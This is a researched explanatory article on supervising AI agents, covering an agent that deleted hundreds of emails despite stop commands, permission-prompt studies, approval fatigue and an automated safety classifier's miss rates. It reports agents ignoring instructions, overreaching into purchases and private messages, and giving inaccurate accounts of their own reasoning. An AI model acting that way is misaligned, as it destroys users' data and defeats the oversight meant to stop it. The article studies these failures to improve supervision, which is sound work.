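# Working with AI systems that act on their own: how human-AI collaboration has to change

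## What changes when an AI system acts instead of answering?

In the first years after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, human-AI collaboration mostly meant that a person typed a question, a language model answered, and the person decided what to do with the answer. An AI agent is a system that plans and carries out several steps towards a goal, using tools that change things outside the conversation. A chatbot might only draft a reply to a landlord about an inspection, while an agent would find the landlord's email, write and send the reply, and put the inspection in the calendar. With an agent, the person mostly sets the task, supervises it and checks the result. An incident from early 2026 shows how badly this can go, even for someone who knows the technology well.

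### The inbox

Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, works on making AI systems do what people intend. In February 2026 she was trying out OpenClaw, an open-source agent that had come out the previous November. It runs on the user's computer and, according to Krebs on Security (2026), is most useful when it has complete access to its owner's digital life, including their inbox, calendar, files and chat apps.

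For weeks, Yue let the agent work on what she called a toy inbox, and it did well. Then she had it work on her real one. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, which reproduced her posts, she asked the agent to suggest what it would archive or delete and told it "don't action until I tell you to".

The real inbox was far bigger. A language model can take in only so much text at once (its context window), and when a long session fills that space, the agent's software compresses the earlier material. According to Yue, her instruction was lost in this process, called compaction, and the agent began deleting emails. She sent "do not do that" from her phone, then several messages ordering it to stop, but it kept deleting. She ran to her Mac mini, where the agent was running, and killed its processes. By then hundreds of emails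 were gone. The agent later apologised and said it had added a hard rule to its memory, "show the plan, get explicit approval, then execute", but this rule, like the lost instruction, was only text for the model to read.

The account rests on Yue's posts and screenshots, and PC Gamer (2026) allowed that none of it might be real. A user on X told her that the word "stop" by itself would have aborted the run; her screenshots show only variations on it. The cause is also uncertain. Yue had earlier removed every "be proactive" instruction she could find in the agent's configuration files, but she wrote that she might have missed something. Still, in any of these versions, the limit on the agent's behaviour was a sentence in a conversation, with no separate mechanism to prevent the deletions.

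### What acting changes

If a chatbot had given Yue the same bad list of emails to delete, she would have seen the mistake and ignored the list. When an AI system acts, its mistake takes effect before anyone sees it. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) drew two lessons from the incident: an instruction in ordinary language is not necessarily an enforced boundary, and once an agent is running, human intervention may come too late. The harm from intervening late depends on the action, since a person can often recover a deleted email from the trash but can't retrieve one that has reached someone else's inbox.

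Yue also handed over decisions along with the labour. Delegation means giving an agent a task and the authority to decide how to do it, as when a manager tells an assistant to "sort out the venue". Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) argue in *Babysitting AI Agents* that handing over this discretion is unavoidable, because people delegate in short, under-specified sentences. "Fix a piece of code" leaves open which files to touch, whether to rewrite or patch, and what counts as fixed. The agent decides all of that, as well as how to report its work to the user. Older automation had less discretion because it was limited to actions and workflows that its designers had fixed.

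It is easier to hand a task to an AI system than to hand over responsibility for it. At the Mobile World Congress in Barcelona, where Yue's inbox came up on the main stage, the researcher Kate Crawford warned of "accountability laundering", her term for companies blaming the algorithm when something goes wrong. She demanded an audit of the whole chain of an agent's actions, so that someone can establish what failed and who is responsible (Ahmed, 2026, *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'*).

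Such an audit needs a record of the steps, and so does ordinary checking. A person checking an answer judges one piece of text, but a person checking delegated work also has to judge a sequence of actions, and a bad sequence can produce a good result. Even if a tidy inbox was just what Yue wanted, the agent tidied it in the wrong way. Mittal and colleagues cite work by Pochampally and colleagues on "delegation regret", in which users often regretted that an agent had overstepped its authorisation even when they rated the final output a success. An agent's trace is the record it shows of its plan, reasoning and actions, and someone who looks only at the output will miss anything that appears only in the trace. In their own study of 73 experienced users, Mittal and colleagues found that people considered the most severe failures the hardest to notice. The participants rated described scenarios,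 so the study didn't measure what people catch, but the ratings come from people who use agents regularly.

### Some terms for supervision

Oversight is what a person does, well or badly, to direct, watch, stop, correct or check an agent. Yue's instruction not to act and the run to the Mac mini were both oversight.

"Human in the loop" is a narrower term, meaning that a person must take part before the system's action goes ahead. A payment system that holds every transfer until a clerk clicks "release" has a human in the loop. With agents, this usually happens through permission prompts, which ask the user to approve one action before the agent carries it out. *Avatar Intelligence* (2026) distinguishes this from a human on the loop, who steps in at a small number of checkpoints while the agent handles routine decisions, and a human out of the loop, who mainly audits afterwards and revises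 the rules. Whether Yue was in the loop depended on how the system was built, not on her belief that she was.

Situation awareness means knowing what a system is doing, what that means and what is likely to happen next. A person who sees a spinning icon knows that the agent is busy, but may not know that it is comparing hotels, has dropped the price limit or will pay next. The idea comes from human factors research, the study of how people work with machines, and it explains much of that field's interest in partial automation. Designers had traditionally given each task either to the person or to the machine. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) examined levels in between, which researchers had proposed to keep operators involved enough to understand the situation and cope when the automation failed.

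Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when other evidence shows it is wrong. In one well-known case, a ship's crew followed an electronic chart for more than 24 hours after the GPS signal had dropped out. They missed signs from boats in the area, lights on the shore and a change in the colour of the water, and learned of the failure when the ship ran aground. A traveller using an agent makes the same mistake by reading "free cancellation" in its summary and paying, although "non-refundable" is in plain view on the booking page. Yue's mistake was different because she had no contrary evidence in front of her. By her own account, weeks of good results on an easier task had made her overconfident.

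### Grading autonomy

The best-known scale of automation comes from underwater robots. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how operators could control remote vehicles and their mechanical arms with different amounts of help from a computer. Their original table ran to three pages. Most later writers use a condensed version, which goes roughly like this:

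1. The computer gives no help, and the person decides and does everything.
2. The computer offers a full set of options.
3. The computer narrows the options to a few.
4. The computer suggests one.
5. The computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves.
6. The computer allows a limited time for a veto, then acts.
7. The computer acts, then always informs the person.
8. The computer acts, and informs the person only on request.
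9. The computer acts, and itself determines whether to inform the person.
10. The computer decides and acts with no regard to the person.

Systems that only answer go no higher than level 4. Acting begins at level 5, where the system asks for permission first. Yue asked for level 4, with a move to level 5 only when she said so. Instead, the system ignored her messages and operated close to level 10.

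Engineers in the 1970s took care to give operators a way to take back control from automated systems. In one system under construction at MIT, an operator could program a mechanical arm to unscrew a nut and drop it in a box, then let the arm work on its own. To take over, the operator pulled on the control stick or pressed a STOP button, which ended all action until the operator signalled again. The same researchers expected that as computers replaced some human functions, the demands on the remaining ones would grow. Part of the reason is that people who only monitor a task lose practice at doing it, though they may have to take over.

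A single scale doesn't show which parts of a task are automated, though. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) splits the work into four functions, each of which can be automated to a different degree: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. This describes Yue's request much better than one number does, since she wanted the agent to read the mail, sort it and propose deletions, but leave the deleting to her. The paper also proposes judging a design first by its effects on people's workload, situation awareness, complacency and skill, and only then by factors such as the machine's reliability and the consequences of its errors. The ten levels remained in use anyway, and Sheridan remarked in 2000, with some surprise, that people had taken them more seriously than expected.

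### Five roles for the user

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) grades autonomy by what is left for the user to do. It defines five user roles: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. The paper illustrates them with a research report, but booking a three-night conference trip to Lisbon shows the differences just as well.

A traveller who acts as an operator plans the trip and does most of the work. They open the airline's site, compare flights and choose one, while the agent suggests search terms and, when asked, summarises a cancellation policy or fills in a form. Feng and colleagues think this suits high-stakes work that needs expertise, and people who want to learn the task.

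As collaborators, the user and the agent plan together. For example, the agent drafts a travel plan with flights, a hotel and an airport transfer. The traveller deletes the transfer, decides to choose the hotel himself and leaves the flight search to the agent, and the two work in parallel. If the agent keeps reloading the same sold-out fare, the traveller can take over the browser and finish the booking by hand. The user and the agent communicate more often in this arrangement than in any other.

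When the user's role is that of a consultant, the agent takes over the lead and asks about preferences, such as whether a direct flight matters more than arriving early or whether a twenty-minute walk to the venue is acceptable. The traveller answers by message and can pause the agent or ask it to redo a step, but may not be able to edit the itinerary directly or take the task back. Much then depends on whether the agent asks the right questions in time.

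When the user is an approver, the agent contacts them only when it can't continue alone or isn't allowed to. A traveller booking a trip, for example, might first list the actions that need approval, such as payments and anything involving a passport number. The agent then picks the flight and the hotel, shows its plan for information only, and stops at the payment page. A user in the consultant role would have been asked what matters to them in a hotel, but the approver is asked whether to book a particular one, after the agent has already weighed price against location. Feng and colleagues see a risk that approvers will stop paying attention and rubber-stamp whatever appears.

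A traveller who is only an observer gets an itinerary and a log. If the card fails, the agent looks for another way to pay, and if the hotel is full, it books a different one. The traveller can watch all this but can intervene only with an emergency off-switch, which does not cancel a flight the agent has already booked.

*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a method for sorting a company's agents by risk, adopts Feng's five user roles and requires stricter governance as the user's part shrinks. The role names can mislead because a rival scale by Morris and colleagues (2023) gives similar names to the AI. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes that scale's "AI as a consultant" as a system that contributes only when a person calls on it. In Feng's scheme, the user is the consultant and the agent runs the project.

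### Autonomy as a design choice

Researchers disagree about whether AI systems move up these scales as they improve. Morris and colleagues come close to saying they do, because they tie higher levels of autonomy to progress in capability. Feng and colleagues separate the two. They define autonomy as the extent to which a developer has designed an agent to operate without user involvement, and capability as how well the agent performs. Under these definitions, a very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before every action, while a simple agent that runs calculations unsupervised in the background all day has a lot. So the same model with the same tools could book the Lisbon trip in any of the five ways.

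There are good reasons to hold a capable agent back. The traveller may find it quicker to choose than to explain their preferences, and in other work the person may need the practice or be legally answerable for the result. But Feng and colleagues concede that involving the user may add errors the agent alone would have avoided when the material is too complex for the user to follow.

Their proposal for measuring autonomy is less convincing. An evaluator would first run the agent without help, then add user involvement step by step until the agent passes an accuracy threshold, and assign the level based on how much help it needed. But an agent that passes without help gets the top level regardless of how its developer designed it to operate. Measuring how much help an agent needs is useful, but it is much closer to measuring capability than the design decision they set out to isolate.

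Developers and the organisations that use an agent share the choice of how much autonomy it gets. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) treats this as a question of how much accountability an organisation is willing to assume for the agent, which depends on the model, the software around it and the workplace's procedures. In the paper's five-level framework, most real applications are expected to stay within the lowest three levels, which go no further than multi-step tasks under human supervision.

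The consultant and approver roles also depend on the agent's capability, because they work only if it can tell when to stop and ask. The agents in *Agents of Chaos* (2026) could send email, run commands on a computer and manage files, but could not reliably recognise when a task exceeded their competence or when they should defer to their owner. The rule "ask before any consequential action" is easy to write, but an agent that cannot tell which actions are consequential may still do damage while trying to follow it.

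## How do people supervise agents in practice?

Agents don't reliably notice when they should stop and ask, so a lot depends on what their users do. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, provided some of the first large-scale numbers on this. It covers sessions in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and about a million individual actions by agents that Anthropic's customers built on Claude.

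### Approving less, interrupting more

According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, Claude Code by default requires users to approve every file it writes and every command it runs. Users can turn off these permission prompts, and they do so more often as they gain experience. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%.

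Experienced users interrupted the agent more often than newcomers, which suggests they were still paying attention. Anthropic counted interruptions per turn, where a turn runs from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or the user stops it. Newcomers with around 10 sessions interrupted 5% of turns, and more experienced users about 9%.

The two trends are compatible because a person who checks each step beforehand has little need to interrupt. Suppose a developer asks an agent to rename a function throughout a project, and the agent tries to change a file that should stay as it is. If the agent needs approval for each edit, she can refuse that one. Turning off the approval prompts saves her dozens of clicks, but then she has to spot the unwanted edit after it happens and stop the run. This matters little for code, since developers can restore earlier versions.

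Anthropic concludes that experienced users haven't given up oversight and that the interruptions indicate "some form of active monitoring", but the interruptions are fairly weak evidence of such monitoring. When Anthropic had Claude sort a sample of 500,000 interruptions by reason, users supplied missing technical context or a correction in 32% of them. In another 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user had enough help to carry on alone. Nobody measured whether the interruptions were right or came in time, or what users missed in the roughly 91% of turns they didn't interrupt.

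Newcomers and veterans may also differ in more than experience, which weakens the comparison between them. The auto-approval figures cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by mid-February had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have been more relaxed about approvals from the start. They may also take on harder tasks, which need more correction. All of this evidence concerns one product, analysed by the company that sells it, in a field where people can test the finished work by running it.

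The data on customers' agents are broader but less detailed, because Anthropic could see only individual actions and not whole sessions. Claude judged that a person was involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but only 67% on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Across all tasks, 73% of actions appeared to have a human in the loop "in some way", which is a looser test than required approval. This figure is probably too high, since Anthropic found that Claude sometimes reported human involvement where there was none. Only 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible, or about 8,000 in a sample of almost a million.

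### Do people hold agents back too much?

Most turns in Claude Code are short, but the longest ones grew between late September 2025 and early January 2026. The median stayed near 45 seconds, while the 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes. It rose smoothly, without jumping when new models came out, so better models were probably not the only cause. Users may also have come to trust the agent with longer jobs, and the product itself was improving.

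Anthropic sees a "deployment overhang" here, meaning that models can handle more autonomy than they exercise in practice. It also reports that between August and December, Claude Code's success rate on its own staff's hardest tasks doubled, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. There is further evidence from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, which estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% chance of completing tasks that would take a person nearly five hours.

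The five hours are how long a person would need, though, not how long the agent runs, and Anthropic grants that the figures aren't directly comparable. A 50% success rate is also a poor reason to leave an agent alone, unless it's easy to find out which tasks failed. Agents may well be able to finish more than people let them attempt, but that doesn't make it safe to stop watching them. Most of Anthropic's own employees said they could "fully delegate" no more than 20% of their work.

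The longest turns also became somewhat shorter after mid-January. Anthropic suspects this was partly because the number of users doubled and partly because people returned from holiday hobby projects to more tightly defined work.

Anthropic argues from these findings that regulators shouldn't require people to approve every action, since this would add friction without necessarily improving safety. The company has a commercial interest in that conclusion. But automated checks can replace some human approvals. In Claude Code's auto mode, a separate classifier reviews each action for signs of danger, such as mass deletion of files, before the action runs.

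### Four kinds of oversight work

Usage logs record that someone stopped an agent, but not what they were looking at or why they hadn't stopped it sooner. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) asked developers directly, interviewing 17 who used coding agents at least weekly in their jobs. Thirteen had at least seven years of programming experience, and twelve worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. The interviews took place in July and August 2025, so they describe work with much weaker agents than today's.

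The developers did much of their oversight before the agent started, whereas oversight in earlier research mostly meant watching an agent and reviewing its output.

**Control set in advance** means settings and standing instructions that limit the agent before it gets a task. One developer kept a list of things the agent must never delete. If the software enforces such a list, the list still holds when the agent loses an instruction from the conversation, as Yue's agent did. Another developer maintained a file that explained the codebase to the agent, and considered it the most important asset. Others used the defaults. One had no say because a different team had set up the agent.

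In **co-planning**, the person and the agent edit and agree on a plan before the agent carries it out. A developer might ask why the plan has two components where one would do, get a revised plan, and split the job into pieces that are easy to test separately. When the plan kept missing the point, one participant wrote the few crucial lines of code and left the rest to the agent. Another had learned from experience not to skip planning, because the agent, left alone, would make an important technical decision in one part of a project, forget it hours later and decide differently elsewhere. This division of labour seems to be common, since Anthropic found that Claude Code's users make about 70% of the planning decisions but only 20% of the execution decisions.

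The hard part of planning is knowing how much to spell out. One developer compared it to asking for a route from X to Y with a break at T. An agent may take this literally and build a program that always goes X, T, Y, when the developer wanted one where the length of the stop could vary.

**Live monitoring** was rare. Most participants never looked at the agent's reasoning unprompted, and those who did only glanced at it. They relied on rough signs of trouble, such as an unusually long run. Intervening didn't always help. One developer found that an agent kept going wrong after being corrected, so the only remedy was to stop it, rewrite the prompt and start again. Dhanorkar and colleagues suspect that people didn't watch because they had already split the work into small tasks, which the agent finished quickly.

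This seems at odds with the "active monitoring" that Anthropic inferred from its logs. The discrepancy may arise partly because people can interrupt an agent just for taking too long, even if they aren't following its work. Slowness was among the most common reasons for interruptions in Claude Code.

Participants discussed **later review** more than any other kind of oversight. How thoroughly they reviewed code depended on what it was for. One developer approved every line because colleagues would make decisions in meetings that relied on the developer knowing exactly how the code worked. Another, who often built demos, was content to let the agent "run wild". Review took longer than people expected because they hadn't written the code. One participant spent quite a while working out how to change a font size. Whenever the agent fixed a mistake, the developer had to reread everything in case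 it had changed something else.

### Shortcuts in review

The developers couldn't read everything closely, so they looked for signs that the work was probably fine. Many treated passed tests as proof that the code was correct. A test runs part of a program on chosen inputs and compares the result with the expected one, which is much quicker than reading the code. One developer thought that with good enough tests, nobody would need to look at the code.

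Tests cover only the cases their author thought of. An online shop's checkout could pass its tests for orders of one and ten items and still produce a negative price when a customer enters two vouchers. Some participants had the agent write the tests as well. A single misunderstanding of the task can then end up in both the code and the tests, so the tests pass even though the code is wrong.

Participants also judged the work by whether the plan was sensible. Once they had agreed on a sensible plan, they assumed the agent had followed it, and one participant didn't care what it did along the way. That assumption can be wrong, since Yue's agent did not follow her instructions.

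Developers also made a habit of skimming file names, function names and the agent's own summary of its changes. An agent's summary is a weak check on its own mistakes. One participant estimated that the agent was wrong about its own reasons 10% of the time, and so confident that there was no way to tell.

Finally, developers tended to trust the agent in areas they knew little about. One shipped a feature in Go, a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier, after reading every line and deciding the code "looked legit". Another gave two agents the same prompt and felt safer when they agreed, though agents can make the same mistake, especially if they were trained on similar material. Dhanorkar and colleagues see signs of automation bias here, but the problem was that these developers knew too little to find evidence that the agent was wrong, not that they ignored it.

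The researchers defend the shortcuts as necessary adaptations to systems that produce more than anyone can read. That defense is reasonable for a prototype, but for other work it depends on how many mistakes get through, which can't be measured through interviews. The participants were also mostly delegating small tasks, and the same habits could work much less well on a job that runs for hours.

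### Supervision outside programming

Programmers were the first to use agents on a large scale, so most of the evidence is about them. The largest studies of other work are still about chatbots. Anthropic (2026) announced that it had let three outside groups design their own studies of its usage data, each covering about 250,000 conversations. The groups were free to publish results inconvenient for the company.

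One of these groups, at Stanford, has published its full analysis. In *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied 249,834 conversations from two weeks in April and May. All were ordinary chats on the Claude.ai website, and none came from Claude Code or Anthropic's other agentic products. According to an Anthropic appendix, the pilot also left out Team and Enterprise accounts, so it misses a lot of company work. In nearly all these chats, the person could presumably check the answer before using it.

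In 72% of conversations the person led and Claude assisted, and in 18% Claude did all or nearly all of the work. The balance varied with the task. Claude mostly worked alone in 59% of conversations about making presentations, but in only 5% of those about personal medical questions.

People also brought serious work to the chatbot. Among conversations with a task, 56% were at least "consequential", meaning the task affected outsiders, was hard to undo or could cost a lot. That is about 37% of all conversations, because 34% had no task to rate. Anthropic's announcement described the 56% as over half of conversations, without this adjustment.

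Users were more careful when more was at stake. The share who used Claude's output word for word fell from 21% on trivial tasks to 13% on high-stakes ones, and conversations grew from 6.5 to 12.4 turns. Substantial reworking rose from 46% on trivial tasks to 60% on consequential ones, then dropped to 52% at the highest stakes, where more people asked for explanations instead.

In their results, Shao and colleagues interpret this drop as people scrutinising the output most closely before relying on it, but in their conclusion they worry that oversight may weaken "precisely where it matters most". Each interpretation could be true of different people. Someone with a contract to sign, for example, can ask what a clause means even if they couldn't write a better one.

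These users planned much less than the developers in the Microsoft interviews. Most gave Claude vague, high-level goals, and in 41% of conversations they asked for the whole output at once. This often caused problems later. About half of all conversations contained friction, which the study defines as anything that slowed the user's progress. In 42% of those cases, both the user and Claude were at fault, typically because the user left something out and Claude guessed wrong. In a chat, correcting a wrong guess takes another message or two, and the exchange often helps people work out what they want. When users challenged Claude's reasoning, for example, 82% of the conversations ended productively. An agent, however, may act on a wrong guess before anyone replies.

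The exact percentages may be inaccurate, because Claude assigned all the labels and the researchers never saw the conversations. To test each label, they compared a Claude model's judgements with their own on ten conversations from a public collection. Agreement was 56% at first, and they rewrote the instructions until it reached 100%. This was a limited test, because the sample was small and they had adjusted the instructions to fit it. Anthropic also warned that some of the outside groups' questions worked well on the public collection but produced misleading categories on real Claude conversations.

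### How far developers and employers limit agents

Programmers' own accounts suggest that most keep agents under close control. Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026) surveyed 1,100 developers and other professionals in late April for the programmers' question-and-answer site. Some 59% used agents at work, up from 31% a year earlier. The survey also asked whether they let agents complete tasks without intervening, and *Agents on a leash* breaks down the answers like this:

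| Answer | Share | What it meant |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 36% | Reviews everything before the agent changes or opens a file |
| Rarely | 24% | Reviews most of the work and stops the agent often |
| Sometimes | 19% | Leaves simple tasks to the agent but often halts complex ones |
| Often | 15% | Leaves simple and complex tasks to the agent, but monitors closely |
| Mostly | 6% | Lets the agent work for long periods without intervening |

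The post also reports that 60% of respondents block agents from making unapproved system changes. This probably describes people's own habits rather than a company rule, because 60% is exactly the sum of "never" and "rarely". Reviewing "everything" may also mean less than it sounds, given how the Microsoft developers described their reviews. Employers seem to have been a smaller obstacle. Only 28% agreed that policies from IT or security teams stopped them from using agents, and 63% disagreed.

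Stack Overflow's larger annual survey, *Developer Survey 2026* (2026), had 30,903 responses. In it, 48% trusted AI output when they could easily verify it, and only 7% trusted it for many tasks including important decisions. A companion post, *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), reports that 67% used AI to write code in areas they knew well, but only 20% used it to deploy, run or troubleshoot production systems, the live systems customers depend on. So people mostly use AI where they can check its work, and much less where a mistake takes effect immediately. However, the respondents aren't a random sample of programmers. Our World in Data points out that they chose to take part, and that frequent users of the site are more likely to see the survey.

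Some employers let agents change live systems without a person's approval. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports on an August survey by the technology outlet VentureBeat. Among respondents whose organisations deployed autonomous agents, 56% said their organisations either already let agents make certain changes to live systems with only automated checks or were preparing to within a year. The figure was 75% in July. Company policies rarely change that much in a month, so the drop may partly reflect who answered.

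## Does approving an agent's actions one by one keep it within bounds?

The usual alternative to an automated check is a permission prompt, which blocks an action until the user allows it. If the user refuses, the agent has to find another way or give up. Unlike Yue's instruction to her inbox agent, a permission prompt is part of the software, so the agent can't lose track of it. But the prompt only helps if people refuse the right actions, and experiments from 2026 give very different estimates of how often they do.

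### Why people stop reading

Suppose a developer asks an agent to find out why a program crashes. The agent lists some files, runs the tests, installs a missing package and runs the tests again, and the developer has to approve each step. After thirty harmless commands she approves the next one without reading it, and it deletes a folder. Approval fatigue is this decline in attention after approving many prompts, nearly all of them harmless.

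Research on older security warnings suggests that people can start tuning out repeated warnings within minutes. *Harnessing the Challenges and Solutions to Improve Security Warnings*, a review of that research, describes a study in which the time people spent on a repeated message fell from about 15 seconds to 2 after three exposures. People can even tune out a new warning if it resembles familiar ones, according to *When information security depends on font size*. An agent's request to run a dangerous command normally appears in the same box as its harmless requests, with the same buttons, so people may tune it out too.

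Some programmers admit that they don't read permission requests carefully. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed a larger group, of whom 107 answered questions about permissions. Of these, 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% that they skim them and 21% that they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, and the true share is probably higher because people were describing their own diligence. One interviewee thought careful checking defeated the purpose of a fast tool, since "every 10 seconds I have to click something". But most respondents said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges.

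Approving actions one by one keeps an agent within bounds only if the approval prompt makes clear what each action will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and users' files, and user review played a part in 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt showed a command without its effect on the files (a few reports involved both). For instance, approving "python3 setup.py" permits whatever code the script contains, even though the command looks routine.

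According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of permission prompts. Its earlier *How we built Claude Code auto mode* put the figure at 93%. A high approval rate doesn't prove that people have stopped paying attention, because 97% of the prompts may be harmless. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude shows them, and infers that they examine plans more closely. They may well do so, but people also expect to revise plans, and a developer can reject a safe one because she wants something else.

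Users' efforts to avoid the approval prompts are better evidence that they find them tiresome. In Anthropic's data, 62% of users had used the mode that skips all prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, the text commands that control a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the prompts off.

### One dangerous command among ordinary ones

Approval rates don't measure how many approvals were mistakes. To find out, Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 testers for a coding study in a purpose-built test environment. The testers knew that the vendor was evaluating them, but not which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so nothing dangerous could run.

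The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode, the automated check in Claude Code, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

Adding human review to the check would have raised the share of commands stopped only from 89.0% to 89.6%. The check blocked 800 commands that testers approved, while testers refused only 6 (about 5%) of the 116 commands that the check let through.

Testers also did worse as sessions went on. They caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the check's performance stayed about the same. This fits approval fatigue, but fatigue within a session explains only a small part of the failure, since testers approved about five in six dangerous commands even early on. Some may have brought the habit of clicking "allow" from earlier work, and others may not have understood the commands.

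The true figure for ordinary work could be higher or lower. The testers weren't working on their own code and had nothing of their own to lose, which could have made them careless, but knowing they were being evaluated could have made them more careful. Anthropic sells the product, and it published the result in its announcement that auto mode would be the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. It didn't list the dangerous commands, so outsiders can't judge how obvious the danger was. It also didn't report how often testers refused harmless commands. Still, only a very large bias could explain the whole difference between 13.6% and 89%.

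Anthropic's evidence from real use is weaker. Anthropic took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, and had a model rate how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm meant damage on the scale of deleting rows from a live database. Among sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of auto mode sessions.

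These percentages cover only flagged sessions from users who had agreed to share their data, so they are not the rates in everyday use. Users also chose which mode to work in. Anthropic recommends manual review for high-stakes changes to live systems. If users follow that advice, manual sessions will include more of the work that could do serious damage, and they could look worse even if the two kinds of review were equally good.

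### What the automated check gets wrong

Auto mode checks only some actions. According to Anthropic, Claude can read and search files without a check, and it can edit files inside the project without one because developers can undo those edits. Most other actions, including shell commands and changes outside the project, go to the classifier, which is itself a language model.

The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't sway its decision. A quick first pass errs on the side of blocking, and in tests on Anthropic employees' ordinary work it would have stopped 8.5% of harmless actions. A slower second pass reasons about the actions the first one flagged, which lowers that rate to 0.4%. When the classifier blocks an action, Claude looks for a safer approach. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a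 session, the user has to approve actions manually again.

The second pass also lets more bad actions through. Anthropic collected 52 real actions in which Claude had gone further than the company's employees wanted. The quick pass missed 6.6% of them, and the full process missed 17%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but misjudged whether the user had agreed to it. Like the agent, the classifier has to interpret vague requests. If a user says "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed set of code changes), the classifier could treat this as consent to a force-push, which overwrites the project's shared history.

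Ambiguous requests seem to be a general weakness. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) independently tested auto mode on deliberately ambiguous tasks and found that it missed considerably more than 17%, partly because it doesn't check file edits.

Anthropic said in the same early account that switching to auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who reads every prompt carefully, and that the mode is "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review" on high-stakes infrastructure. The 2026 experiment doesn't contradict this, because it measured typical reviewers rather than careful ones. But an organisation that relies on manual approval needs some reason to think its reviewers are more careful than the testers.

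### When supervising is the whole job

People did much better in an experiment that Yan ran in early August 2026 with 113 US adults who didn't work in software. They supervised a simulated assistant through one day of emails, errands and travel plans. Eleven of the assistant's 18 actions were necessary for its tasks, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport. The other seven were overreach, meaning that they went beyond what the person had asked for, such as trying to buy a lounge pass or read the person's private messages.

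Each participant used one of three permission designs:

- **Approval of each action:** the person allowed or denied all 18 actions.
- **Automated review:** a model let some actions through and referred the others to the person.
- **Standing rules:** before the day began, the person chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information.

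People who were asked to approve each action blocked 142 of 238 overreach actions (about 60%) and let through 94% of the necessary ones. Automated review blocked 54% of overreach actions, and standing rules blocked 40%. After statistical adjustment, standing rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than approval of each action (95% confidence interval: 8.1 to 32.1 points).

The automated review itself worked well. The model let eight actions through and referred ten to the person, including all seven cases of overreach, but people then approved 46% of those. Blocking everything the model flagged would have prevented all the overreach, but it would also have stopped three of the eleven necessary actions, including the airport ride. In Claude Code's auto mode, by contrast, the classifier can block an action without asking anyone.

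The standing rules failed mainly because people avoided making them strict. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, which sent most decisions back to them during the day, and then approved 133 of the 199 overreach actions they were asked about. Only 15 overreach actions ran automatically because of an "allow" rule. "Never" would have been the best rule for private information, since the assistant had no need to read any that day, but 23 of 35 people chose "ask". That was reasonable for someone who didn't know what the assistant would try to do, but it postponed the decision until they were looking at a request that seemed helpful.

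How often people approved an action also depended on what it was:

| Overreach action | Approval of each action | Automated review | Standing rules, when asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
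| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% | 30% | 48% |
| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |

Some of these approvals were probably not mistakes. Yan defined overreach by what the task required, and a traveller may be happy for an assistant to call the airport. Excluding that call, people reviewing actions one by one blocked about 68% of the overreaching actions. But participants weren't always following a settled preference. People in the standing-rules group were asked 56 times to approve something they had earlier said the assistant should never do on its own, and they approved it 24 times.

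Yan's experiment can't show why people with standing rules approved more. They saw only the actions for which they had chosen "ask", so their prompts differed from the other groups'. Yan also assigned extra participants to that group late in the study to increase its size, though the result was similar without them. Participants felt about equally in control under all three designs, including the one that protected them least.

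### Why 60% in one study and 14% in the other?

The most obvious difference is how often bad actions came up. Anthropic's testers saw one bad action in a session that could run past 50 prompts, while over a third of the prompts were for actions that overreached when Yan's participants approved each action.

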